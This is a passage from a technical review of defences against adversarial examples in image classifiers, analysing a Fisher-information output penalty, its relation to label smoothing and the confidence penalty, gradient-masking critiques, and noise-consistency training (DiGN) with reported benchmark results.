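| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 9 | 0.667 | 3 | 0.333 |

The trace in probabilities falls as the prediction becomes less confident, so penalising it discourages confidence. The trace in logits rises instead, so penalising it encourages confidence. Applying the same recipe to G = JᵀBJ, by dropping J and taking the trace of B, gives this second penalty, μ(1 − Σₖ pₖ²). The derivation contains no reason to prefer one version to the other.

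The conflict arises because a trace adds up the sensitivity to a unit step along each coordinate, and a unit step in probability differs from a unit step in the logit. Raising a probability from 0.05 to 0.06 requires an increase of about 0.19 in that class's logit, whereas raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 requires only 0.04. For an unlikely class, a fixed step in probability is therefore a large change, while a fixed step in the logit hardly changes the probability.

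If the prediction is described by the coordinates 2√pₖ, one for each class, the Fisher information is the identity matrix for every prediction. Its trace is always K, the number of classes, so penalising the trace would have no effect on training.

The KL divergence between two nearby predictions is the same in all these descriptions because the matrix and the step change together, but the trace of the matrix depends on the description. The trace of the input Fisher information also depends on the units, and storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides it by about 65,000. This is a much less serious problem, because an attacker's limit ε is a limit on pixel values, which makes the choice of units obvious. There is no such obvious choice for the softmax output, because attackers don't take steps of fixed size in it.

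### Are confident predictions fragile or stable?

Shen and colleagues conclude from their penalty that an image classified very confidently is sensitive to perturbation and vulnerable to attack, because some other class then has a probability near zero, which makes Σₖ 1/pₖ very large. Zhang and colleagues conclude the opposite from the input Fisher information. When the classifier is confident, the weighted spread of the logit gradients is small, which they interpret as a stable region. In their account, near-uniform predictions are the ones that a small perturbation can easily flip.

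Both conclusions follow from the formulas if one holds a different factor fixed. With two classes and a logit difference of slope w, the input Fisher information is the output Fisher information multiplied by the squared slope of the probability:

| p | Output information, 1/(p(1−p)) | Squared slope of p | Input information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.0625 w² | 0.25 w² |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.0081 w² | 0.09 w² |
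| 0.99 | 101 | 0.0001 w² | 0.01 w² |

The softmax flattens as p approaches 1, and the squared slope of the probability falls faster than the output information rises. If the slope stayed constant, the second column would be enough to answer the question, and Shen and colleagues would be right. Zhang and colleagues account for the changing slope, but their comparison assumes that w stays the same.

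More confident predictions are harder to flip when we compare different images under one linear classifier. This doesn't hold when we compare two classifiers, since rescaling the logits changes the confidence without moving the decision boundary. A penalty that changes confidence produces a different classifier, so we can't predict from either view whether it will help.

An earlier attempt to gain robustness through saturation went badly. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained MNIST networks with a penalty that pushed the units of every layer, including the one just before the softmax, into the flat parts of their response. Their convolutional network classified 99.33 per cent of clean images correctly and 98.45 per cent of images attacked with FGSM at ε = 0.25. Under the same attack, an ordinary network of the same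 design scored 5.62 per cent and one trained on FGSM examples scored 83.83 per cent. They also analysed the saturated networks with Fisher information, this time keeping the Jacobian, and found that large movements in pixel space changed the output little.

Within weeks, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge published a rebuttal, *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017), showing that the attacks had failed for numerical reasons. The gradients of the saturated networks were either exactly zero or too unstable to use, and a simple stabilisation made the attacks succeed. This is called gradient masking, and it is strong evidence against treating flat, confident predictions as safe. It doesn't show that unconfident predictions are safer, but it does suggest one practical benefit of the output penalty, which keeps probabilities away from 0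 and 1 and so makes this numerical failure unlikely.

Shen and colleagues argue that softer predictions need not reduce accuracy, because a prediction is correct as long as the right class ranks first, even if its probability is modest. This is correct, but it applies equally to attacked images. If the penalty only flattened the probabilities and left every ranking unchanged, clean accuracy would stay the same, and so would the set of adversarial examples.

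### Results against the spectral attack

Any case for the defence must therefore rest on its experiments. Shen and colleagues trained three networks with and without the penalty. Without it, a small network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer reached 99 per cent accuracy on MNIST, an 11-layer version of VGG reached about 90.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, and a 14-layer ResNet reached about 98.5 per cent on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of more than 50,000 photographs of road signs in 43 classes.

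On MNIST, the fooling ratio under the spectral attack fell steadily as they raised μ. At μ = 0.022, it was below 10 per cent for perturbations of l2 size 6, and accuracy on unaltered test images was 98.8 per cent. A size of 6 is very large for an image of 784 pixels. They calculate that changing every pixel by 10 of its 255 grey levels gives a size of only 1.1, and they call a size of 1 large.

The fooling ratio also fell on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with a suitably chosen μ. But the paper reports clean accuracy with the penalty only for MNIST, where nearly every reasonable network scores close to 99 per cent. A drop in accuracy would be easier to see on CIFAR-10.

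Shen and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network, trained with μ = 0.02, using three other single-step methods: FGSM, a version of it that steps along the gradient itself, and a version that steps towards a chosen wrong class. All three had low fooling ratios for small perturbations but ratios above 60 per cent at size 6, which makes the headline MNIST result look much weaker. They find these results reasonable because the spectral attack had inspired their defence.

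Their theory instead predicts that, if the top eigenvector of G is the worst direction, a step along it should do at least as much damage as a step along the gradient. This holds only when damage means KL divergence and the steps are small enough for the quadratic approximation to be accurate. At size 6, the approximation may describe the network's behaviour poorly. The penalty may also have separated the two directions by spreading probability over all the rival classes instead of one. The step that changes the prediction most would then not necessarily make a wrong class the most probable.

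The spectral attack was failing to find adversarial examples that other methods could find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists a related symptom among its signs of an unreliable evaluation: an attack that does not reach 100 per cent success even when the allowed distortion is large enough. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) similarly recommends checking that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing at high distortion. Size 6 is not an unlimited distortion, so a low fooling ratio there would not be enough to show that the attack was failing, but the success of cruder attacks at the same size shows that it was failing on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 and GTSRB results come from the spectral attack alone, so they are weak evidence of robustness.

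### Results against other attacks

The most informative test measured the smallest change that each of nine attacks needed to fool the MNIST network. Shen and colleagues ran the attacks with *Foolbox*, a software package of ready-made attacks (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017). In the table, the basic iterative method (BIM) repeats small gradient steps, DeepFool steps towards the nearest boundary of a linear approximation of the network, and the saliency map attack (JSMA) changes as few pixels as possible. The penalised network used μ = 0.024.

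| Attack | Norm | Mean distance, original network | Mean distance, penalised network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | l∞ | 0.107 | 0.170 | 1.59 |
| BIM | l∞ | 0.0726 | 0.1070 | 1.47 |
| PGD, random start | l∞ | 0.0730 | 0.1100 | 1.51 |
| BIM | l1 | 0.0210 | 0.0273 | 1.30 |
| Single gradient step | l2 | 0.00584 | 0.00791 | 1.35 |
| BIM | l2 | 0.00158 | 0.00273 | 1.73 |
| DeepFool | l2 | 0.00215 | 0.00267 | 1.24 |
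| CW | l2 | 0.00145 | 0.00204 | 1.41 |
| JSMA | pixels changed | 28.26 | 48.19 | 1.71 |

Every attack needed a larger change on the penalised network. Shen and colleagues report ratios between 1.3 and 1.8, but their figures range from 1.24 to 1.73. The iterative attacks also needed smaller changes than the single-step ones, as expected when gradients are usable. These results are the best evidence that the penalty had a real effect.

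The l2 rows probably overstate the gain because they appear to report mean squared distances. The values can hardly be Euclidean lengths, since a length of 0.002 would be less than one grey level in a single pixel, and Rauber and colleagues define Foolbox's l2 distance as the mean squared difference per pixel. Multiplying by 784, the number of pixels, and taking the square root gives the length. On this reading, the CW attack needed a typical length of about 1.07 on the original network and 1.26 on the penalised one, an increase of 19 per cent instead of 41. Across the four l2 attacks, the increase in length ranges from about 11 per cent (DeepFool) to 31 per cent (BIM).

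The conversion also allows a comparison with the spectral result. The CW attack typically fooled the penalised network with a change of length 1.26, while the spectral attack at size 6 fooled a nearly identical network less than 10 per cent of the time. One formula in the paper uses ε for the squared length, so the 6 may be a squared length. Even then, the spectral attack would usually have failed at a length of 2.4, about twice what CW needed.

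In the l∞ norm, PGD needed an average change of 0.11 per pixel to fool the penalised network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that people can often still read an MNIST digit after noise of up to 0.3 per pixel. With an average of 0.11, at most 37 per cent of the attacked images could have needed a change above 0.3, and the true share may be much lower. So the penalty made the network somewhat harder to fool, but for most digits it could still be fooled by changes that leave the digit readable to a person.

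### Transferred attacks

Shen and colleagues also made adversarial examples on each network and tested them on the other, to simulate an attacker who cannot inspect the defended network. For the nine Foolbox attacks, the penalised network correctly classified between 96.09 and 98.99 per cent of the examples made on the original network. The original network's accuracy on examples made on the penalised network ranged from 54.33 per cent for FGSM to 97.47 per cent for CW.

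Foolbox looks for the smallest change that works, so its examples barely cross the boundary of the network they were made on, and a different network will often still classify them correctly. Shen and colleagues say this is why the accuracies were higher than they expected. The effect is large for CW, where even the original network, which had no defence, correctly classified 97.47 per cent of the examples made on the penalised network. The penalised network correctly classified 98.79 per cent of those made on the original. The gap is much wider for FGSM (54.33 against 97.47 per cent), but FGSM also needed larger changes on the penalised network, and larger changes are more likely to fool any network. The paper does not compare two ordinary networks trained separately, which would have shown how much of the apparent resistance comes from the penalty.

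Examples from the spectral attack at size 1 reduced the penalised network's accuracy to 92.24 per cent, lower than any of the Foolbox attacks did. The reverse direction has no figure because the spectral attack produced no adversarial examples on the penalised network at that size. Shen and colleagues call the black-box results only "reasonably acceptable" and suggest combining the penalty with other defences.

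### Missing tests

The experiments compare the penalised networks only with undefended ones. Shen and colleagues discuss label smoothing at length and note that its output looks similar, but they did not test a label-smoothed or an adversarially trained network against the same attacks. The modest gains on MNIST may therefore be no larger than those from label smoothing. They ran the broad set of attacks only on MNIST, and they report no robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limits.

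They also did not try an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains that when a defence changes the training loss, attacks that maximise the ordinary cross-entropy may be badly suited to the resulting network. One defence in that study computed its logits as negative distances from a centre for each class, which made them very unlike the logits of a normal classifier. An initial adjustment to the attack lowered the defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 24 to 18 per cent, and the researchers concluded that they needed a loss that better captured how the defence worked. The CW attack in Shen and colleagues' MNIST test partly makes up for the lack of an adaptive attack, because it uses differences between logits instead of the cross-entropy. It needed the smallest l2 changes of any attack on the penalised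 network, which is a reason to expect that a tailored attack would do at least as well.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication or evaluation of the defence. Zhang and colleagues cite it as an example of suppressing the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, but they did not test it, and they measure the eigenvalues of G, which the penalty leaves out.

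## How label smoothing and the Fisher penalty are related

Shen and colleagues noticed that their penalty softens a network's output much as label smoothing does, but they did not work out how close the two methods are. They are close enough that one can translate a value of μ into a value of α. Both add to the cross-entropy a measure of how far the prediction lies from the uniform distribution u, which gives every class probability 1/K. The two measures differ most when the network is very confident.

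### Two measures of distance from uniform

Dropping the constant α log K from the label smoothing loss and dividing the rest by 1−α, neither of which moves its minimum, leave

−log p_y + (α/(1−α)) KL(u‖p)

The Fisher penalty Σₖ 1/pₖ contains a different measure, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ²(u‖p) = Σₖ (1/K − pₖ)²/pₖ

Expanding the square gives (1/K²) Σₖ 1/pₖ − 2 + 1, so

Σₖ 1/pₖ = K²(1 + χ²(u‖p))

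Apart from a constant, Shen and colleagues' loss is therefore −log p_y + μK² χ²(u‖p). Neither this loss nor the label-smoothing loss contains the Jacobian.

The two divergences always satisfy KL(u‖p) ≤ log(1 + χ²(u‖p)), so a prediction with a small χ² divergence also has a small label smoothing term.

### Translating μ into α

Close to the uniform distribution, the two penalties have the same shape. Write pₖ = (1 + eₖ)/K, where the deviations eₖ are small and sum to zero. To second order,

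KL(u‖p) ≈ (1/2K) Σₖ eₖ² and χ²(u‖p) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ eₖ²

The χ² divergence is about twice the KL divergence, so the two losses match when

α/(1−α) ≈ 2μK²

Shen and colleagues used μ = 0.02, among other values, on MNIST, which has ten classes. The right-hand side is then 4, so α = 0.8.

The best prediction for a single image provides a more exact match. If the true class has probability p and the other nine share the rest equally, the penalised loss is

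−log p + μ(1/p + 81/(1−p))

With ten classes and μ = 0.02, the Fisher-penalized loss is smallest when the correct class has probability p ≈ 0.31 and each wrong class has about 0.077. The label smoothing loss is smallest when p equals the smoothed target, 1 − 0.9α, so the two methods have the same optimum when α ≈ 0.77.

Shen and colleagues do not make this calculation, which assumes that their training loss averages the cross-entropy and the penalty over images in the same way. If their code summed one and averaged the other, the effective μ would be different.

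The table repeats the calculation for other values of μ, again with ten classes.

| μ | Best probability for the true class | α with the same optimum | α from the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00011 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The approximation works well for strong penalties, whose optimum is near uniform, and badly for weak ones. Matching the optimum of ordinary label smoothing with α = 0.1 would require a μ about 180 times smaller than 0.02. The Fisher penalty on MNIST was therefore much stronger than the usual label smoothing, and a fair comparison would need a label-smoothed network with α near 0.77 as well as one with α = 0.1.

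Because of the factor K², it is also hard to reuse a value of μ on a data set with a different number of classes. With μ = 0.02 on the 43 classes of the road-sign data, the best prediction would still rank the correct sign first, but with a probability of only 0.039, against 0.023 for each of the other 42 signs. This corresponds to α ≈ 0.98. Dividing μ by (43/10)², or about 18, would bring the equivalent α back to 0.74. Label smoothing needs no such correction, because α is the share of the target spread over the classes, however many there are.

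### Confident predictions

Two losses with the same optimum can still train a network differently, because most of training happens away from that optimum. The derivative of the smoothed loss with respect to a logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude, as with ordinary cross-entropy, but the Fisher penalty's derivative for an unlikely class j is approximately −μ/pⱼ, which grows in magnitude without bound as pⱼ approaches 0.

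The next table gives the derivative of the whole loss with respect to the logit of one wrong class. It uses ten classes and the matched values α = 0.77 and μ = 0.02, and it divides the smoothed loss by 1−α so that the cross-entropy has a coefficient of 1 in both losses. A negative derivative means training raises the wrong logit.

| Probability of true class | Probability of each wrong class | Label smoothing | Fisher penalty |
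|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.056 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.011 | −0.28 | −1.6 |
| 0.991 | 0.001 | −0.32 | −20 |
| 0.9991 | 0.0001 | −0.33 | −200 |

At a probability of 0.5 the two methods push about equally hard. At 0.9991 the Fisher penalty pushes some 600 times harder. The reason is clearest in the logits, where

KL(u‖p) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − (1/K) Σₖ zₖ − log K

The label smoothing term grows in proportion to the gap between the correct logit and the rest, while the 1/pₖ in the Fisher penalty grows exponentially with that gap. Under the Fisher penalty, a few images on which the network is overconfident could therefore dominate the gradient of a training batch, which cannot happen to the same degree under label smoothing.

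The same difference appears between classes within one image. If one wrong class has a probability of 0.01 and another 0.0001, label smoothing pushes both logits up with nearly equal force, whereas the Fisher penalty pushes the second about a hundred times harder than the first. The Fisher penalty in effect sets a minimum for every probability, because if Σₖ 1/pₖ is at most C, every class must have a probability of at least 1/C.

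### The confidence penalty

A third method, the confidence penalty, uses the KL divergence in the other direction. It subtracts β times the entropy of the prediction from the loss, which is equivalent to adding β KL(p‖u), since H(p) = log K − KL(p‖u). Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, points out that swapping the two arguments of the divergence turns label smoothing into the confidence penalty. Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, group the two as methods that raise the entropy of the output.

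The grouping is accurate near the uniform distribution, because KL(p‖u) and KL(u‖p) have the same second-order expansion there. All three penalties then agree if α/(1−α), 2μK² and β are equal, but they differ far from uniform. For example, with ten classes and a common weight of 1/9, which corresponds to α = 0.1 in label smoothing, the true-class probability that minimizes the loss is 0.81 under the Fisher penalty, 0.91 under label smoothing and 0.999 under the confidence penalty.

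The confidence penalty is lenient because it can never exceed β log K. Its derivative with respect to zⱼ is β pⱼ(log pⱼ + H(p)), which goes to zero as pⱼ does, so it does little to make a saturated network less confident. As the network saturates, the gradient from label smoothing stays steady and the gradient from the Fisher penalty grows. The choice among the three terms therefore matters a good deal for avoiding gradient masking caused by saturation.

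### Targets that depend on the input

So far the softened part of the target has been uniform for every image. Damodaran, Fatras and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Regularization (WAR) on Label Noise*, show what happens when it comes from the network itself. Let q = p(x+r) be the prediction at a slightly altered image, where r is the change, within a size limit, that moves the prediction furthest. Their starting loss penalises that movement:

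−log p_y + β KL(q‖p)

The KL divergence equals H(q, p) − H(q), and cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the one-hot label and q merge into a single soft label t:

−log p_y + β KL(q‖p) = (1+β) [H(t, p) − γ H(q)]

t = (1−γ) × one-hot label + γq, with γ = β/(1+β)

Replacing q with the uniform distribution makes the entropy term constant and gives ordinary label smoothing with α = γ. The published lemma weights the entropy term by 1−γ instead of γ because the proof drops a factor of β. At β = 5, which Damodaran and colleagues used in their experiments with this loss, the correct weight is 0.83 and the published weight is 0.17.

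When r is small and limited in l2 length, penalising KL(q‖p) is approximately the same as penalising λ_max(G), the largest eigenvalue of the input Fisher information G, as Shen and colleagues originally planned. By this identity, their plan amounts to label smoothing in which the soft part of the target is the network's own prediction at the worst nearby image.

The two kinds of smoothing can set different targets for the same prediction. Suppose there are two classes, β = 1, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image. If that probability drops to 0.6 on the altered image, the mixed target is 0.8, and training lowers the prediction. If it stays at 0.9, the mixed target is 0.95, and training lets the prediction rise. Uniform smoothing with α = 0.5 sets a target of 0.75 in both cases.

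A network that predicts the right class with near certainty throughout the neighbourhood can bring the input-dependent loss almost to zero. Under uniform smoothing, the loss can't fall below the entropy of the target, which is about 0.50 for ten classes and α = 0.1. So uniform smoothing directly limits only the network's confidence, whereas a penalty on sensitivity limits only how much its predictions change with the input.

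Damodaran and colleagues interpret the entropy term as blurring the classifier's boundaries, since minimising −γH(q) raises the entropy of the prediction q at the altered image. But the cross-entropy on the mixed label also depends on q, and alone it would push q towards the class with the highest probability under p. Together, the two terms pull q towards p, as expected from the original KL divergence. If the training code treats q as fixed, the entropy term has no effect.

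They aimed to cope with wrong training labels, not attacks. On CIFAR-10, with labels swapped between similar classes at a rate of 40 per cent, the KL version reached 82.0 per cent test accuracy, against 76.2 for plain cross-entropy. With clean labels, the KL version scored 91.5 per cent and plain cross-entropy 91.8. Their main method replaces the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance, so that it penalises confusion between some pairs of classes more than others. It reached 84.6 per cent at the 40 per cent noise rate, but the mixed-label identity doesn't extend to it.

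### Is the Fisher penalty better explained?

Shen and colleagues argue that their penalty has a better explanation than label smoothing. They write that label smoothing assumes without good reason that the wrong classes are equally likely, while their penalty is derived mathematically and does not need that assumption.

The χ² identity weakens this claim because it shows that the uniform distribution is built into Σₖ 1/pₖ, just as it is into label smoothing. The best prediction under the penalty also gives every wrong class the same probability. The uniform distribution comes from dropping the Jacobian and taking a trace in one particular set of coordinates, and neither step follows from the goal of limiting λ_max(G).

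Researchers have also proposed several explanations of label smoothing since Shen and colleagues' 2019 paper, but they disagree about what it does. Kudo cites evidence that it makes networks easier to attack, while Yamasaki and Tanaka, in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification* (2023), cite evidence that it makes them harder to attack.

*An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (Chen, Ziyin and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest account of label smoothing when some labels are wrong. Suppose a fraction a of the training labels is correct and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes. A network that fits its smoothed targets exactly has the lowest cross-entropy on clean test data when the target for the labelled class is a, whatever the number of classes. If the test labels contain the same errors, the best target is lower, at about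 0.81 for ten classes and a = 0.9.

In either case, no smoothing is best when every label is correct. By this standard, the optimum of 0.31 at μ = 0.02 would suit a training set in which fewer than a third of the labels were correct, and MNIST's labels are far more accurate than that. But the theory is about test loss, which can be poor even when a network ranks the correct class first on every image. The theory also doesn't cover altered images.

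**Model misspecification.** Yamasaki and Tanaka start from a different view of what label smoothing does. A network that fits smoothed targets does not output the class probabilities themselves but a squeezed version of them, and to recover the probabilities one has to undo the squeeze:

(pₖ − α/K)/(1−α)

The result can lie outside the range from 0 to 1. With ten classes and α = 0.4, it can range from −0.07 to 1.6. A modified method therefore smooths the prediction as well as the target before comparing them. The logits can then grow without limit, as they can under ordinary cross-entropy.

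They then studied the modified method in linear logistic regression with two classes. When the linear model is correct, smoothing uses data less efficiently. At α = 0.8, the method was between 63 and 94 per cent as efficient as ordinary logistic regression, depending on the true parameters. When they placed 5 per cent of the data at a single anomalous point, stronger smoothing tended to keep the estimates closer to the truth. This is probably because a smoothed prediction never falls below α/K, which limits how much one anomalous example can add to the loss.

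Yamasaki and Tanaka regard this as a basis for the adversarial robustness of label smoothing, but the argument has two gaps. First, they model contamination of the training data, whereas an adversarial example alters an image after training. Second, the loss in ordinary label smoothing is unbounded, because −log pₖ grows without limit as pₖ approaches zero, so their theory explains the robustness of a different method that few people use.

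Their CIFAR-10 experiment is more informative about the Fisher penalty. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks for each setting and recorded the lowest test error during training.

| α | Label smoothing | Modified method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| 0.4 | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.6 | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 7.4% |

Ordinary cross-entropy gave an error of 7.8 per cent. Yamasaki and Tanaka conclude that label smoothing helps by changing the loss function, and that squeezing the logits, often presented as its benefit, is harmful. The Fisher penalty also squeezes the logits, and at μ = 0.02 it has nearly the same optimum as the last row of the table. If they are right, the penalty shares the harmful effect of label smoothing but lacks the helpful change in the loss. Selecting the best epoch on the test data makes all the errors look a little too low, but it probably doesn't explain a gap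 of two percentage points at α = 0.8.

An information bottleneck is a representation of the input that retains as much information as possible about the label for a given amount of information about the input. Information means mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Kudo takes the representation to be a class drawn at random with the softmax probabilities. Kudo proves that the outputs which minimise the smoothed loss achieve the best possible trade-off between the two amounts of information on the training set, and that raising α from 0 to 1 covers every level of compression from none to total.

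With ten equally common classes, the label carries log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats of information. The ideal output retains 1.80 nats at α = 0.1 but only 0.17 at α = 0.77.

The proof assumes that the network can produce any probabilities for each training image, independently of its outputs for other images, and that no input appears in the training set with two different labels. The second assumption holds for most benchmarks but not when several doctors give the same patient different diagnoses. Kudo tested a case where it fails, using CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with many human labels per image, and found outputs with a better trade-off than label smoothing gives.

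With that much freedom, the result holds for the Fisher penalty as well as for label smoothing. Under either method, the best output for an image depends only on its label, so all the information T carries about the image is information about the label, which is the condition for an optimal trade-off. The Fisher penalty with μ = 0.02 gives the same point as label smoothing with α = 0.77. Kudo's theorem therefore explains both methods equally well, but it covers only the outputs at the training images, not at the images between them, where adversarial examples lie.

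Kudo's experiments go beyond the theorem. In one, Kudo trained networks to recognise CIFAR-10 images partly covered by handwritten digits, which were irrelevant to the task. With label smoothing, the last layer before the logits held much less information about the digits. Kudo concedes, however, that label smoothing differs from other bottleneck methods in robustness to adversarial attacks, even though an attacker's change is also irrelevant to the task and one might hope that label smoothing would reduce its effect too.

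Weingarten and colleagues report large gains in robustness from bottleneck methods that compress an inner layer of the network. However, those networks also add random noise to the layer, which can itself make attacks less reliable. Compressing only the output evidently does not guarantee the same benefit.

*A Gift from Label Smoothing* (Ko, Yi and Yun, 2022) argues that label smoothing can shrink the missing Jacobian. In the paper, the logits are a fixed linear function of features h(x), which the earlier layers compute. The term that label smoothing adds to the loss is smallest when the features are zero, because all the logits are then equal. If the features are exactly zero at every training image and their slopes cannot change abruptly, the Jacobian at the training images shrinks to zero as the number of images grows.

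This is the only one of the theories that would connect label smoothing to the sensitivity that an attacker exploits. It would apply to the Fisher penalty as well, since Σₖ 1/pₖ is also smallest when all the logits are equal, and it would supply the link that Shen and colleagues' derivation lacks. But its assumptions are far from any useful classifier:

- Zero features at every image mean a uniform prediction for every image. The cross-entropy prevents this, and the theorem leaves the cross-entropy out.
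- Zero is the only minimum if there is exactly one feature fewer than there are classes. A ResNet34 has 512 features, so on CIFAR-10 many non-zero features also give equal logits.
- The images must fill the input space in every direction. The function h = c·x₂ is zero at any number of points on the line x₂ = 0, yet its slope there is c. If natural images occupy a thin surface in pixel space, nothing in the argument limits the slopes that lead off it, and those are directions an attacker can use.

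Ko and colleagues also measured the effect in ResNet34 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As α increased, both the features and their Jacobian became smaller. This measurement is better evidence than the theorem, but rescaling the features would produce the same pattern. With ten classes, the ideal gap between the logits falls from 4.5 at α = 0.1 to 1.4 at α = 0.77. A network can reach the smaller gap by dividing all its features by about three, which also divides the Jacobian by three and leaves every decision boundary unchanged. An image becomes harder to attack only if the Jacobian shrinks by a larger factor than the logit gap does, and Ko and colleagues do not compare the two.

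## Penalising the input Fisher trace and the curvature directly

The trace of G = JᵀBJ includes the Jacobian, so penalising it penalises how fast the prediction changes with the image. Computing the trace exactly takes one gradient per class, and training must then differentiate those gradients with respect to the weights. It takes less computation to estimate the trace by adding random noise to the image and measuring how far the prediction moves.

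### Random noise as a trace penalty

Let δ be Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each pixel value, drawn independently. For small noise the KL divergence between the clean and the noisy prediction is about ½δᵀGδ, which written out is ½ Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ. The average of δᵢδⱼ is σ² when i = j and zero otherwise, so only the diagonal of G survives:

E[KL(p(x)‖p(x+δ))] ≈ (σ²/2) Σᵢ Gᵢᵢ = (σ²/2) tr(G)

If one also draws σ uniformly between 0 and σ_max, the average of σ² is σ_max²/3, and the result becomes

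E[KL(p(x)‖p(x+δ))] ≈ (σ_max²/6) tr(G)

With noise of realistic size, the measured divergence can differ greatly from this estimate, because the measured divergence depends on the prediction some distance from the image. The difference matters most when the classifier is saturated. The table uses the earlier logistic classifier, with slope 4 and probability 0.9, and adds noise with σ = 0.2.

| Logits multiplied by | Trace of G | KL estimated from the trace | Actual average KL |
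|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.073 |

Multiplying the logits by five cuts the trace by a factor of more than 200 but reduces the average divergence only to nearly a third of its original value. Multiplying them by 100 makes the trace vanish but raises the divergence, because the noise occasionally moves the image across the boundary, where the classifier is just as certain of the other class. Some saturation still lowers a noise penalty, but by much less than it lowers a penalty on the trace itself.

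Noise, however, is a weak substitute for an attack. With σ = 0.2, it moves a CIFAR-10 image by an l2 distance of about 11, over 20 times the usual attack limit of 0.5. Nearly all of that movement is in directions that barely affect the prediction, since at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues of G are positive. With σ drawn uniformly up to 0.2, the noise moves the prediction by about 0.0067 tr(G) on average. An attack of length 0.5 along the top eigenvector moves it by 0.125 λ_max(G). To this order of approximation, the attack therefore moves the prediction between 2 and 19 times as much as the noise does, depending on how evenly the trace is spread across the nine eigenvalues.

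### Noise-consistency training

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis built a training method on this average and called it DiGN, for diverse Gaussian noise. For each training image, the algorithm draws a few noise levels between 0 and σ_max and makes one noisy copy at each level. It computes the KL divergence from the clean prediction to each noisy one, averages the results, multiplies by a weight λ and adds the cross-entropy on the clean image. It never computes G. The noise levels vary so that the network doesn't adapt to one particular level. On CIFAR-10, they used λ = 0.2 and σ_max = 0.2.

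They justify the method with their bound on the change in loss, which depends on the size of the gradient and the largest eigenvalue of H. A smaller trace keeps λ_max(G) small. This limits the gradient on images classified correctly with reasonable confidence, and it limits the curvature wherever H equals G. To check this, they moved CIFAR-10 images in random directions. The DiGN network's loss changed less than an ordinary network's, and its gradients and estimated curvature were smaller. Because the directions were random, the test measured average behaviour rather than the worst case, which an attacker would look for.

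The main experiments measured accuracy on images with digital noise. The benchmark applies each corruption at five levels of severity. The noise score averages accuracy on impulse, shot and speckle noise, and leaves out Gaussian noise because DiGN trains on it. Among the other methods in the table, AugMix distorts images with random chains of operations such as rotation and shearing, and penalises changes in the prediction. "Noise only" is DiGN without its consistency term, so the network minimises the ordinary cross-entropy on noisy images. All networks are ResNet-18, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with images of 64 by 64 pixels.

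| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | Noisy | CIFAR-100: clean | Noisy | Tiny-ImageNet: clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 60.3% | 75.8% | 30.6% | 59.1% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 85.8% | 79.3% | 59.5% | 50.0% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| AugMix | 94.9% | 85.0% | 76.4% | 57.0% | 60.4% | 31.3% |
| Noise only | 91.6% | 89.9% | 67.8% | 65.5% | 51.3% | 37.3% |
| DiGN | 93.6% | 90.9% | 72.8% | 68.4% | 56.0% | 39.5% |

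On CIFAR-10, DiGN gained 30.6 points of accuracy on noisy images and lost 0.7 on clean ones. On each of the harder data sets, it lost about 3 points on clean images. Although the tests excluded Gaussian noise, some of the test noise resembled it. Speckle noise is Gaussian noise scaled by the brightness of each pixel, and shot noise is close to Gaussian in bright areas. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, is a better test of generalisation. On CIFAR-10 images with impulse noise, DiGN reached 89.4 per cent accuracy, against 57.1 for ordinary training.

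Most of the gain comes from the noise itself. "Noise only" accounts for 29.6 of the 30.6 points on CIFAR-10, and the consistency term mainly helps to preserve clean accuracy. The expansion used above suggests why the two methods perform so similarly. Averaged over the noise, the ordinary loss on a noisy image is

E[L(x+δ)] ≈ L(x) + (σ_max²/6) tr(H)

and H equals G almost everywhere in a ReLU network. Training on noisy images is therefore also a trace penalty, and at λ = 0.2 it is five times as strong as DiGN's. That may be why it costs more clean accuracy. But "noise only" also never trains on a clean image, which could have the same effect. A network trained on a mixture of clean and noisy images without the consistency term would have separated the two explanations.

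Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis chose their settings for high accuracy on noisy images, and from each training run they kept the network with the highest accuracy on clean test images. Both choices somewhat inflate the reported figures. The effect is probably small compared with the gains, since accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images stayed between 87.2 and 91.0 per cent across eleven settings. On CIFAR-100 it ranged from 62.0 to 68.5 per cent across nine settings, still about twice the accuracy of ordinary training.

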